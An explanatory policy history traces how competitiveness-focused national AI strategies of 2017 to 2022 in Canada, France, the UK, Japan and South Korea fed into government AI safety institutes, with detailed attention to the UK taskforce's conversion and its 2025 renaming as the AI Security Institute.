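# How competitiveness-era national AI strategies turned into safety institutes, 2017 to 2025

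## National AI strategies and AI safety institutes: the background

A national AI strategy is a government document, funded or unfunded, that sets out how a country will develop, use and govern artificial intelligence (AI). An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems, researches their risks and advises the state, usually without power to regulate. Canada, France, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea adopted strategies between 2017 and 2022, mainly to attract researchers, companies and investment. Between November 2023 and January 2025, each also set up a safety institute, mostly by building on existing organisations and budgets. The strategies and institutes therefore share ministries, funding and some vocabulary, and it is an open question whether this limits the institutes' work on safety.

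### What the strategies paid for

Canada's government announced the first funded national AI strategy in March 2017. *Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018), a survey for the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which ran Canada's strategy, lists 18 strategies as of November 2018. It includes only those in which a government had coordinated its policies to get the most benefit from AI with the least harm to the economy and society. That test excluded the United States, which funded a great deal of AI research without an overall plan. Nine of the 18 strategies came with funding and specific policies, and the other nine were "guiding" documents, in which governments or their advisers stated goals for later.

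Dutton sorted the contents of the 18 strategies into eight areas: scientific research; AI talent (university chairs, fellowships, new degrees); skills for the wider workforce; industrialisation, meaning start-ups, business clusters and private-sector use; ethical standards; data and digital infrastructure; AI inside government; and social inclusion. Research or industrialisation ranked first in 15 of them. The early strategists did not ignore harm, and a strategy could include funding for an ethics council or for work on explainable AI. Dutton ranked priorities within each strategy, not spending between countries, and he looked only at what each government had announced at the start.

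Canada set aside C$125 million for CIFAR to spend on research chairs, graduate training and cooperation among Toronto–Waterloo, Montréal and Edmonton, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). In March 2018, France committed €1.5 billion to a network of research institutes, open data, start-ups and "national champions". The UK's AI Sector Deal of the same spring combined research fellowships, science teaching, digital infrastructure and an advisory AI Council with more than £300 million of private investment. South Korea budgeted nearly US$2 billion and planned five research centres and six graduate programmes to train 5,000 specialists. Japan published a guiding document and had begun to act on it by late 2018.

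Later rounds of spending shifted further towards computing and commercial use. Canada's strategy now has pillars for commercialisation, standards, and talent and research, the last of which includes access to advanced computing, according to the *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* from ISED, the federal innovation ministry. France put €1.1 billion into a second phase, from 2023 to 2025, to spread AI through the economy, according to a national audit court document on Vie publique, a government information site. The competitiveness framing describes AI mainly as a source of growth, talent and national standing.

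### From ChatGPT to five institutes

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, later called the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Governments that had been planning for growth also began to plan for accidents and misuse, and they took the main steps within about two years.

- April 2023: the UK government announced a taskforce on the most advanced models, with an initial £100 million. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, trace the institute model back to it.
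- May 2023: the G7 group of large economies, with Japan in the chair, began the Hiroshima AI Process. In October its members added a voluntary 11-point code of conduct for developers, according to Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024*.
- 1–2 November 2023: the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the second day the UK government (2023) recorded all five countries among those that backed joint testing of the next generation of models. It launched its own institute the same day, in UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.
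- 14 February 2024: Japan launched an institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency. The announcement is METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024); METI is the industry ministry.
- May 2024: at the AI Seoul Summit, ten countries and the European Union announced an international network of institutes. South Korea's science minister promised one at a state electronics laboratory, as reported in Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*.
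- 12 November 2024: Canada launched an institute with C$50 million over five years, the figure in the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024).
- 27 November 2024: South Korea opened its institute near Seoul, an event covered in The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024).
- 31 January 2025: France launched INESIA, the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI. It joins existing agencies without creating a new legal entity, a director at the public research institute Inria explained in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025).
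- 10–11 February 2025: France hosted the next summit in Paris, on dates that its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2025), also gives. The French government had renamed it the AI Action Summit.

Most of the launches came close to an international summit or meeting. The UK launched its institute at its own summit, Canada and South Korea opened theirs in the month when the international network first met in San Francisco, and France launched one ten days before the Paris summit. Summit diplomacy probably explains much of this timing. It explains much less about why one institute sits in an industrial promotion agency and another in an electronics laboratory, which has more to do with the bodies of the strategy years.

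### What an institute does, and what a regulator does

The UK government's founding paper for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set out three jobs: evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) described the same three functions for institutes in general.

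An evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. An institute's staff first define a question, such as whether a model could help an amateur break into a computer network. They then choose or build relevant tasks and decide how to score them. When they run the model, they record the settings so that others can compare results, and they try to get its best performance, because a badly prompted model looks safer than it is. The institutes' network completed guidance on these steps in 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by AISI, the UK institute. To test safeguards, staff attack the system, by hand or with automated tools, and see what gets through.

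Such tests are called pre-deployment testing when staff run them before a developer releases a system. A clean result at any stage is only limited evidence that a system is safe. The UK government warned in the founding paper that evaluators may fail to find the limits of a system's capabilities, and it ruled out declaring any system "safe".

The other two jobs are research and information exchange. The UK institute's planned research included better evaluation methods, tools for finding bias in training data, and safer ways of building systems. Competition law and worries about intellectual property discourage rival companies from sharing what they know about risks, but a public body can act as a go-between.

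Not every institute does all of this. Araujo and colleagues studied the UK, US and Japanese institutes and counted standards among the core functions. They noted that Japan's institute had announced it would do no research and development of its own. It was more likely to adopt tests that others had built. The institutes therefore include both laboratories and coordinating offices.

A regulator can demand documents, forbid conduct and punish violations. The European Union's AI Office has such powers under the EU's AI Act, including requesting information from model developers and applying sanctions. The UK government wrote that its institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that, three years on, the UK institute still cannot compel a company to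 hand over a model and depends on the goodwill of developers.

Whether this is a weakness is disputed. Araujo and colleagues argued that a small expert body without powers avoids heavy procedure and political fights, and that companies have reason to cooperate with it while the government might otherwise legislate. That incentive lasts only as long as companies find the threat of legislation believable. The arrangement is common. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found that almost every evaluation body in places that host no developer of the most capable models lacked power to act on its findings.

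### Two meanings of safety

People who write about AI safety use the term in two senses. One covers the reliability and ethics of ordinary systems, such as whether a hiring tool discriminates, diagnostic software fails on unusual patients, or a chatbot leaks private data. The other covers severe risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Such a system might help someone make a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, or its human overseers might lose control of it.

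The governments at Bletchley leaned towards the second sense. They jointly declared that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI and named misuse, loss of control, cybersecurity and biotechnology, though they also mentioned disinformation. The UK government at first gave its institute a remit covering both senses, from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely". In February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. By contrast, the remit of France's INESIA covers every kind of system that the AI Act regulates, advanced or not.

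A remit can therefore be broad in one sense and thin in the other. People who worry about discrimination will see the British change as a loss, while those more concerned about engineered pathogens may see a gain in focus.

### Layering, conversion and path dependence

Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen argued in *Beyond Continuity* (2005) that gradual adjustments can transform an institution without anyone abolishing it, and they described several ways this happens.

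Layering means adding new tasks to an existing body while the old ones continue. A public library that starts to lend power tools still lends books, but if tool lending grows faster than book lending, the library may become a different kind of institution. Conversion means turning an existing body to a new purpose. The American charity now known as the March of Dimes began in 1938 to fight polio. Once a vaccine worked, its leaders kept the organisation and its fundraisers but switched its focus to birth defects.

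James Mahoney and Thelen argued in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010) that the kind of change depends on whether defenders of the old arrangement can block it and how much room the rules leave for interpretation. When defenders are strong and the rules are tight, reformers can neither remove the old tasks nor reinterpret them, so they add new ones alongside, which is layering. Reformers who face weak defenders and loose rules can redirect the whole body, which is conversion. On this theory, an agency with secure programmes and a fixed legal purpose should gain a safety unit and otherwise carry on much as before.

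Paul Pierson's "Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics" (2000) uses "path dependence" for processes in which each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more likely, because staying becomes more attractive relative to switching. The causes include set-up costs, accumulated skill, the benefit of doing what others do, and expectations about what others will do. In the standard example, manufacturers build QWERTY keyboards because typists know the layout, so new typists learn it too.

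Pierson distinguished path dependence from the loose idea that the past matters. An institute's location inside an old agency is evidence only for the loose idea. Showing path dependence would require evidence that the institute became harder to move over time, for instance as it signed contracts, hired staff on the host's terms and built partnerships around the host's laboratories.

### The question in testable form

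The institutes could have inherited their host bodies (the ministries, agencies or research organisations they sit within), their funding arrangements and their framing from the strategies. Each of these could have narrowed, widened or had no effect on an institute's mandate, meaning the tasks it is officially assigned and those it is instructed not to take on.

A host narrows an institute's mandate if the institute's tasks are limited to the host's earlier work. It widens the mandate if it brings laboratories, data or legal standing that a new body would lack. It makes no difference if institutes with very different histories end up in the same position. Dutton found no coordinated American strategy in 2018, yet the US institute of 2023 also began without regulatory powers. The lack of such powers is therefore poor evidence that a strategy shaped an institute.

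Housing a safety institute in an older organisation is also weak evidence that the institute grew out of an earlier AI strategy. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the bodies governing AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Governments use the organisations they already have, whatever their earlier plans for AI.

Funding is easiest to trace in Canada, where part of the safety institute's research budget goes to CIFAR, which received the 2017 funds. The money moves through a contribution agreement, a contract under which the federal government pays an outside body to run a programme on stated terms. If this arrangement narrowed the institute's mandate, the funded projects should cluster around what CIFAR's existing scientists already studied, leaving questions outside their expertise unfunded. If it widened the mandate, the institute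 should have reached researchers whom a new office could not have recruited in its first year.

Framing is harder to pin down, because a minister can praise growth at an institute's launch without changing its work. The usual economic argument for safety is that people and firms use more AI when they trust it. The UK government wrote that safer systems would "pave the way for increased adoption", and the French testing laboratory LNE (2025) gave a similar reason for INESIA. Kim Myuhng-joo, the first head of the South Korean institute, came closest to the language of the earlier national strategies when he presented the institute as a way to help Korean companies deal with risks to their global competitiveness.

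Araujo and colleagues report that some critics of the first institutes had the opposite worry, that bodies so specialised in safety might neglect competitiveness, innovation and fairness. If the framing affects the work, institutes whose leaders rely on the adoption argument should favour tests that reassure buyers over tests that might delay a release. Otherwise, their published tests should look much like those of other institutes.

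## What the strategy documents of 2017 to 2022 promised

Before ChatGPT, the five governments' AI strategies dealt mostly with research, skills and industry. Dutton began his 2018 comparison of the strategies with a McKinsey forecast that AI could add US$13 trillion to economic activity by 2030, and he described them as a way "to drive growth and competitiveness in an AI world". The first round of documents hardly mentioned severe risks from advanced systems. The one clear exception among the five countries came from the British government in 2021.

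### How Dutton sorted the strategies

Dutton judged how much money and attention each of the 18 strategies gave to each of his eight policy areas. Industrialisation was the top priority in eight strategies and scientific research in seven, but research was among the top three in 16 strategies and industrialisation in only 13. Inclusion ranked lowest, just below the future of work. Five strategies covered all eight areas, while seven covered four or fewer.

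A careful analyst in 2018 saw no need to make safety one of the eight areas. Explainable AI (systems whose decisions people can trace) counted under ethical standards, and a grant for making AI systems more robust would presumably have counted as scientific research. The grid is therefore weak evidence of how much any government cared about safety.

Dutton also grouped the strategies into types. Canada and South Korea had research-and-talent strategies, which paid almost entirely for laboratories, specialists and graduate training, so for them competitiveness mainly meant competing for scientists. France and the UK had comprehensive strategies, with money for nearly all eight areas, and Japan had a guiding document. None of the five belonged to his industrialisation type, which covered governments such as Denmark's and Taiwan's that mainly wanted companies to use AI.

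*L'ère de l'IA* (Dutton, Barron and Boskovic, 2018), the French edition of the same report, profiles each strategy on a single page, covering its funding, overall aim and measures in each area.

| Country | Document and date | Money announced, in US$ at July 2018 rates | Areas with an entry, out of eight | Overall aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, March 2017 | 95 million | 4 | Raise the country's international profile in AI research and training |
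| Japan | AI Technology Strategy, March 2017 | None | 6, two of them doubtful | Industrialise AI in priority sectors linked to social problems |
| France | National AI strategy, March 2018 | 1.75 billion | 7 | Strengthen the French AI ecosystem, use public data, fund chosen sectors and make rules for AI |
| United Kingdom | AI Sector Deal, April 2018 | 1.24 billion | 8 | Bring government and business together to make the country a world centre for AI |
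| South Korea | AI R&D Strategy, May 2018 | 1.95 billion | 3 | Become a major AI player by 2022 and catch up with the United States and China |

The sums are not directly comparable, because the British figure combines money from government, universities and industry, and the French one covers five years. Still, Canada announced about a twentieth as much as South Korea. The two doubtful Japanese entries, on ethics and on government services, repeat the Italian entries almost word for word, probably because of a copying error, so they are poor evidence about Japan.

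### Five governments in their own terms

All five aims concern industry, research or national standing, and only the French one includes making rules for AI. The governments differed more in how they wrote about rules and ethics. *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence* (Radu, 2021) quotes the South Korean government calling it critical to "remove regulatory obstacles to innovation". The Japanese government wanted to combine the "wisdom of industry, academia and government" so that AI would find lasting uses in society.

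The French text is the most interesting of the five for the later history. It admits that ethical thinking was lagging behind practice, and argues that ethics "would be necessary for the acceptance of AI". The same adoption argument was later made for safety. The French testing laboratory LNE justified INESIA on similar grounds in 2025, seven years after the argument appeared in French policy. That does not prove that anyone copied it, since it is an obvious argument for any official who has to defend spending on caution.

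In Politics + AI's *An Overview of National AI Strategies*, a country guide compiled in 2018, Dutton wrote that Canada's new institutes, research chairs and national programme all served the country's "international profile as a leader in AI research and training". British ministers presented their Sector Deal as a partnership with business. Radu lists the UK, China and the United States as the countries that wanted to lead AI development worldwide.

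Who drafted the texts may explain some of this. The French government largely followed a report by one person, the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani. The British government commissioned a review of the AI industry from the computer scientist Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, a former IBM vice president, and adopted many of its 18 recommendations six months later. In South Korea, a start-up founder led the presidential-style committee on what officials called the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which had 25 members from the private sector and five from government. Radu concludes that industry was dominant from the drafting stage on. Groups like these would have known a good deal about investment and hiring. The finished documents don't show whether their members raised worries about advanced systems and then dropped them.

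### What scholars found in the texts

Radu's study is the most useful here because it covers all five countries. From the strategies that governments had published by February 2019, she selected the 12 that dealt only with AI and were available in English. She searched them for words such as "authorities", "business" and "responsibility", then read the surrounding passages closely because the keywords alone missed too much.

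She finds that every government except the Chinese and the American emphasized ethical principles, and almost none proposed limits on how people could develop or use AI. She attributes the lack of limits to a fear of stifling innovation and to uncertainty about a new technology, and she compares AI with the internet, which governments regulated only once security and legal problems had spread.

Radu found that governments claimed ambitious roles for themselves but were vague about how they would fulfil them. She uses the term "functional indetermination" to describe how officials deliberately left open which tasks belonged to the state and which to companies. The French government, for instance, chose four sectors for state engagement and left out banking and insurance because it considered state involvement there undesirable. Most governments also planned advisory councils on AI or data.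 Industry generally held at least a third of the seats, while rights groups had a weaker presence, including in Britain and Canada.

Her account of who was to run the strategies is directly relevant to which organisations hosted the safety institutes. The Japanese and French governments asked existing ministries to coordinate the work, and the Canadian government went through CIFAR. The British government set up a new unit, the Office for AI, between two departments. Three of the five governments were therefore using existing organisations for AI well before any of them considered a safety institute. This is a real continuity, but it is weak evidence that the institutes grew out of the strategies.

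Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, asked what kind of story governments tell about AI. They took the official strategy documents of China, the United States, France and Germany from 2016 to 2020, read them without regard to country, grouped the recurring themes, and worked out how the themes fit together. Of the five countries covered here, only France is in their sample, represented by Villani's report, a speech by President Emmanuel Macron and a government website.

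Bareis and Katzenbach found nearly the same story everywhere, in which AI is arriving whatever anyone does, the nation must have it because its rivals will, and leaders must step in because nobody knows how things will turn out. They point out that if the technology is unstoppable, it is hard to see what is left for a leader to decide. But the goals differed a great deal. American officials praised the free market, and Chinese planners wanted AI to help maintain social stability. Macron spoke of human progress and warned against an "Orwellian syndrome" in which technology becomes an instrument of control.

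They argue that warnings of risk were part of the competitive story, because a frightening future makes a leader who promises to manage it look necessary and makes unpopular decisions easier to justify. If so, there is no simple contrast between a growth era and a safety era, and a minister could have moved from promising growth to promising protection without changing the message much. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because politicians also warn about dangers that exist, and their words will often be the same in both cases.

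Bareis and Katzenbach go further and claim that strategies create path dependence, perhaps even lock-in, because governments commit money and reputation to their visions. They studied documents and did not follow what happened to the programmes afterwards, so the evidence for this claim is thinner. They also concede that such visions meet resistance and unforeseen obstacles. By Pierson's standard, the claim needs evidence that changing course became harder over time, which strategy papers cannot provide.

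Later researchers have mostly covered more strategies in less depth. In *How countries write their AI futures* (2026), Antoine and Chalmers scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scoring does not depend on particular keywords, so two strategies can score similarly even when their vocabulary differs. They then used a clustering procedure to group countries with similar scores. Canada, France and South Korea were in a group whose strategies balance ethics and regulation against other aims. Japan was grouped with China, India and Singapore, whose strategies give more weight to the economy and public services. Britain was in a growth-oriented group with the United States.

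The strategies of the five countries that built institutes do not fall into one group, so no common style of strategy explains why all five did so. Britain, which set up the first institute, is in the group that gives growth the most weight. Evidently a government with a growth-minded strategy may still pay for safety tests, and an interest in ethics does not by itself lead to such tests sooner. But Antoine and Chalmers used each country's most recent document, so their map describes present strategies better than those of 2018.

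*Strategically Constructed Narratives on Artificial Intelligence*, which covers policies from 33 countries, also found change over time. It identifies six common narratives whose weight varied by country and year. A country's 2017 policy document is therefore not a reliable guide to what its officials thought in 2022.

### What "safety" meant

Accidents, deliberate misuse and loss of control do not appear in any of the five 2018 profiles. South Korea's ethics entry is blank. The French entries come closest to a programme of protection, with an international group of experts to draft an ethical framework, transparency for all public algorithms, privacy, and state investment in companies whose AI does not discriminate. The British government promised a centre for data ethics and innovation, and Canada's strategy funded a CIFAR programme on AI and society. These commitments concern the ethics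 and reliability of ordinary systems, the first of the two meanings of safety.

South Korea's profile does list *sécurité*, alongside defence and medicine, as a field for large projects. The French word can mean either safety or security, but in both senses it refers to a field where people would use AI to provide protection, and nobody proposed checking the AI itself.

The gap in the five countries' profiles may partly reflect their length, since a one-page summary could easily omit a warning deep inside a long document. But Dutton and colleagues did record safety where they found it. Singapore's profile lists AI safety and AI alignment (making a system pursue the aims its makers intend) among the topics of a call for research proposals, next to explainability and creativity. The profile of the United Arab Emirates mentions a possible law on the safe use of AI. The gap therefore probably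 reflects the documents fairly well.

There was already research on accidents in AI systems. Dario Amodei and colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, before Canada announced its strategy, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, later listed the paper among guidelines for AI, alongside the 2017 Asilomar principles and professional codes of ethics. But governments that wanted to attract researchers and companies had little reason to give safety its own heading, particularly when the AI systems of 2017 could do so little.

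Radu noticed that only the Chinese, French and American strategy documents refer to military interests in AI, although much of the world's investment in the technology had a military purpose. A government may therefore be interested in a subject that its strategy leaves out.

### The British strategy of 2021

The British government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 replaced the Sector Deal as its main statement of AI policy and set out a ten-year plan to make the country an "AI superpower". Most of it covers investment, skills, AI adoption across the economy, and pro-innovation regulation. But in the governance section, ministers wrote that they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Such a system, still hypothetical, would match people at most kinds of work and pursue aims its makers did not intend.

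The 2018 profiles of the five countries contain nothing like this passage, which came out more than a year before ChatGPT and two years before the Bletchley summit. British officials had put the most speculative of the severe risks into a competitiveness strategy without waiting for a public scare.

The British government's practical promises were modest. It undertook to coordinate work across departments on assessing long-term AI safety and risk, including a review of its own technical expertise. It did not announce a laboratory or a programme for testing private companies' models. Britain was therefore more exceptional in its concerns than in its commitments. A reader in 2021 could reasonably have read the passage as a gesture to a small group of concerned researchers.

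The passage's earlier date does not show that it led to the later institute. That would require evidence that the officials who wrote or read it went on to set up the taskforce of 2023, or that ministers used it to justify the money.

### What reading the texts cannot settle

National AI strategies were public documents written with an audience in mind. Researchers at HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, described such strategies as packed with "grandiose ambitions" and short on how to achieve them. Japan's government began to carry out its strategy even though it had no money attached, so neither ambitious language nor the lack of a budget is a reliable guide to what happened next.

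Some analysts compare what strategies say with the resources and policies behind them. In a study of 54 strategies, the Stimson Center, an American research organisation, distinguishes the priorities in a text from what it calls "policy depth", which includes the institutions and money that a country has committed. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) likewise examines whether governments' goals match their policy instruments. Both approaches improve on counting themes, but neither can show whether an agency spent its money as planned.

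Findings can also depend on which document is chosen. Antoine and Chalmers placed the United States on their map using its 2025 Action Plan, and they acknowledge that the shorter legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put it elsewhere. The same problem affects South Korea, where Radu mentions a 2016 strategy for a single sector and Dutton profiled the R&D strategy of May 2018. A line from one may not represent the other.

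Canada's 2017 strategy had no policies on privacy, data or skills because, as Dutton explained, the government kept those elsewhere. Its difference from France's strategy on privacy reflected how the two governments divided policies among documents, and doesn't show that Canada cared less about the issue. Omissions of safety call for the same caution, since a government could have dealt with dangerous uses of AI through its defence, police or cybersecurity agencies and never mentioned them in a plan for research.

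Statistical methods also have trouble showing how much a passage in a strategy mattered. *A Systematic Assessment of National Artificial Intelligence Policies*, for example, applies topic modelling to the policies of 25 countries and counts how often eleven ethical principles appear. In topic modelling, software finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and the researcher names each group. This works well for subjects that fill many pages, such as education or data, but it can easily miss a warning of a sentence or two, such as the British passage on artificial general intelligence. It also reveals little about whether an official fought for a promise or a drafter added it at the last minute. To find out how much the British warning mattered, one has to look at what officials in London did over the following two years.

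## United Kingdom: from a taskforce for national capability to the AI Security Institute

The 2021 warning about "non-aligned" AI had no visible effect on the British government's next large decision about AI. In April 2023 ministers put £100 million into a taskforce meant mainly to give the country its own AI capability. By November they had turned it into the AI Safety Institute, so safety went from one aim among several to the whole purpose in about seven months. A new government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but the legal position of the people doing the work has hardly changed since 2023.

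### Who ran the strategies

The AI Sector Deal of April 2018 was part of an industrial policy under which Theresa May's government made agreements with whole industries. The Office for AI ran the deal and answered to both the business department and the department for digital policy and culture. Two advisory bodies, the AI Council and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, date from the same period. The Office for AI also oversaw the National AI Strategy of September 2021.

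In February 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, formed the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) by combining the science side of one of the Office for AI's parent departments with the digital side of the other. The Office for AI, which had run the strategies, moved to DSIT, and the safety institute later developed in the same department. This is the most direct organisational link between the two periods.

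But when money arrived for the most advanced models, ministers gave it to a new taskforce, separate from the Office for AI, that reported directly to Sunak and to Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary. They had first mentioned the taskforce in March 2023, in an update to the government's foreign and defence policy. In the full announcement a month later, they referred to that update and to a white paper on AI regulation, but not to the 2021 strategy. Any influence the officials behind the 2021 warning had on the taskforce was not public.

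### A taskforce for "sovereign" capability

*Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the UK government's announcement of 24 April 2023, is the best evidence of what ministers originally wanted. The Foundation Model Taskforce was to "ensure sovereign capabilities and broad adoption of safe and reliable foundation models". Foundation models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are large AI models that developers train on huge amounts of varied data so that people can adapt them to many tasks. Ministers used "sovereign" to mean capability that the country held for itself, so that its public services could benefit.

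Ministers said the taskforce would spend the money on "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", which would create openings for British firms, and they expected the first pilots in public services within six months. They cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple national productivity growth, and a forecast that the technology would raise global GDP by 7 percent over a decade. They also said the taskforce would make the UK "globally competitive" and help direct about £900 million that the government had already promised for a supercomputer and other computing power for AI research.

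Ministers modelled the taskforce on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce, which was set up to get a product developed and bought quickly, a different job from finding out whether a product is dangerous.

The taskforce also had a safety purpose from the start. Ministers wanted it to act as a "global standard bearer for AI safety", and they used the adoption argument to justify this. Donelan went further, saying that the greatest capability Britain could develop was in the safety and reliability of these systems, and that the taskforce would prioritise this. Her statement is the best evidence against reading the taskforce as a purely industrial project that safety people later took over.

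By safety she meant that a hospital or a firm could rely on the product, a narrower meaning than the word had taken on by the autumn. In April neither she nor Sunak mentioned biological weapons, AI-assisted cyberattacks or loss of control. The only person quoted in the announcement who spoke of protecting national security was Marc Warner, head of the AI company Faculty.

### How the purpose changed

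In May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth chair of the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had warned against a race to build "God-like AI" in an April essay in the *Financial Times*. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reports that in September the government changed the taskforce's name to Frontier AI Taskforce and published a first progress report.

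On 2 November, the last day of the Bletchley summit, ministers divided the taskforce's work. The institute took over the safety research and evaluations, along with the research team, Hogarth as chair and the external advisory board. According to the UK government's founding paper for the institute, two other "core parts" of the mission, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the country's AI capabilities, stayed in DSIT as policy functions. Safety, a supporting aim in the April announcement, thus got a permanent institution, while the announcement's central tasks went to the department's policy staff.

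Ministers also began to describe the taskforce's past differently. In the founding paper they called it "the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI". At the launch the UK government said the taskforce had spent four months building the first team in any G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier AI. A day later, Markson wrote in a magazine for civil servants that building this team had been the taskforce's aim since its creation in April, though the April announcement did not suggest this.

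The new description affected how ministers counted the money. In November they presented the initial £100 million as funding for AI safety and said that no other country was providing as much, although in April they had intended the same sum for infrastructure and procurement. Neither document shows how much went to each purpose. The comparison with other countries is therefore somewhat suspect, even if Britain really was ahead.

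### Conversion and layering at once

The taskforce itself underwent a conversion in November 2023. Its chair, advisers, researchers and funding carried over, while its purpose changed and its old tasks went elsewhere. The change also happened under the conditions that Mahoney and Thelen associate with conversion. No statute fixed the taskforce's purpose, and after seven months few officials or firms could have come to depend on the original plan. Sunak, who had founded the taskforce, wanted the change, so no one had to overcome his opposition.

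For DSIT, the same event was layering, because the department kept its work on growth and public services and gained a safety institute. People who had wanted the taskforce for industrial reasons lost very little, which probably helps explain why there was so little resistance. The original theme of national capability also survived. By February 2025 the government had a Sovereign AI unit, which signed agreements with AI companies, and by October 2026 it had a Sovereign AI Fund, which invested in British ones.

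"Conversion" may be too strong a word, though, because the taskforce had little time to settle into its original purpose and spent its first two months without a chair. It would be almost as accurate to say that Sunak changed his mind. More importantly for the history of the strategies, the taskforce dated from 2023. The Office for AI, which came from the 2018 strategy, neither became the institute nor ran it.

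The institute inherited useful computing power from the competitiveness programme. Ministers gave it priority access to the AI Research Resource, a £300 million network that was to include Isambard-AI in Bristol, one of the most powerful AI supercomputers in Europe. They had justified this spending mainly as a way to keep British science and industry competitive, but safety researchers need the same machines, and a new office starting alone would have waited years for them.

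### An annual sum, and no powers

Ministers promised that every year until the end of the decade, the institute would receive the same sum they had set aside for the taskforce in 2024 to 2025, as long as it could show that it still needed that much public money. They did not state the amount in the founding paper. The money would come from the government's research and development budget, which they expected to reach £20 billion the following year.

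Because the institute is funded from the research budget, it competes with universities and laboratories for money and has to keep proving its worth. A food or aviation regulator, by contrast, has duties set by Parliament, and ministers who cut its budget have to explain who will carry them out. However, the institute's funding promise runs to 2030, which is long by the standards of British public spending, and the Labour government elected in July 2024 kept the institute that its Conservative opponents had founded.

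Along with the statement that the institute "is not a regulator", ministers wrote that it would not determine government regulation and that an evaluation was not a pass/fail test or a condition for release. These limits fitted the white paper of March 2023, which left AI to existing regulators such as those for medicines, finance and data protection. The institute's job was to supply those regulators and ministers with knowledge. Access to models depended on pledges that companies had made to the taskforce, and ministers said only that they would "seek" the same for the institute.

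### From "Safety" to "Security"

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, a few days after the Paris summit. He wanted it to reflect the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, for instance on ways to stop people from using AI to make abuse images. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

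Growth was also part of the reasoning. The UK government expected the change to raise public confidence in AI and "drive its uptake across the economy", and in the same release it announced the Sovereign AI unit's agreement with Anthropic. A month earlier it had published an AI Opportunities Action Plan by Matt Clifford, who had advised Sunak on setting up the taskforce. The Labour government thus kept its Conservative predecessor's idea that security makes adoption possible, in nearly the same words.

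Kyle insisted that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change". In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on 24 February, Kyle (2025) went further, saying that the name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Hogarth, still the chair, agreed that the focus had been on security from the start.

Kyle's claim was wrong about the mandate. In the founding paper, ministers had listed societal impacts as one of four likely priorities for evaluations, covering biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms, psychological effects and damage to democracy. They had also suggested research on detecting bias in training data and on assistants that trap users in "filter bubbles". The claim may have been closer to the truth about what staff did, because listing a likely priority did not mean that they worked on it.

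Ministers said in 2025 that the institute would not work on freedom of speech, but its founding paper had never assigned it that subject. They may have mentioned it partly for an American audience. Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration, and on the day of Kyle's announcement the American vice-president, JD Vance, used his own speech in Munich to attack European governments, including Britain's, over free speech. Mark Say, in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, also connected the renaming with the dispute over the Paris declaration, though no public document proves the connection.

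Kyle also widened the institute's scope in some respects. He told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers release the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work). His list in Munich left out loss of control, but ten days later he told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with this.

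| Task | April 2023 | November 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-service uses and national AI capability | Taskforce | DSIT policy staff | Government outside the institute, including the Sovereign AI unit |
| Tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks | Not mentioned | Institute | Institute |
| Loss of human control | Not mentioned | Institute | Institute |
| Bias and discrimination | Not mentioned | Institute | DSIT, outside the institute |
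| Fraud and child sexual abuse images | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Institute, with the Home Office |

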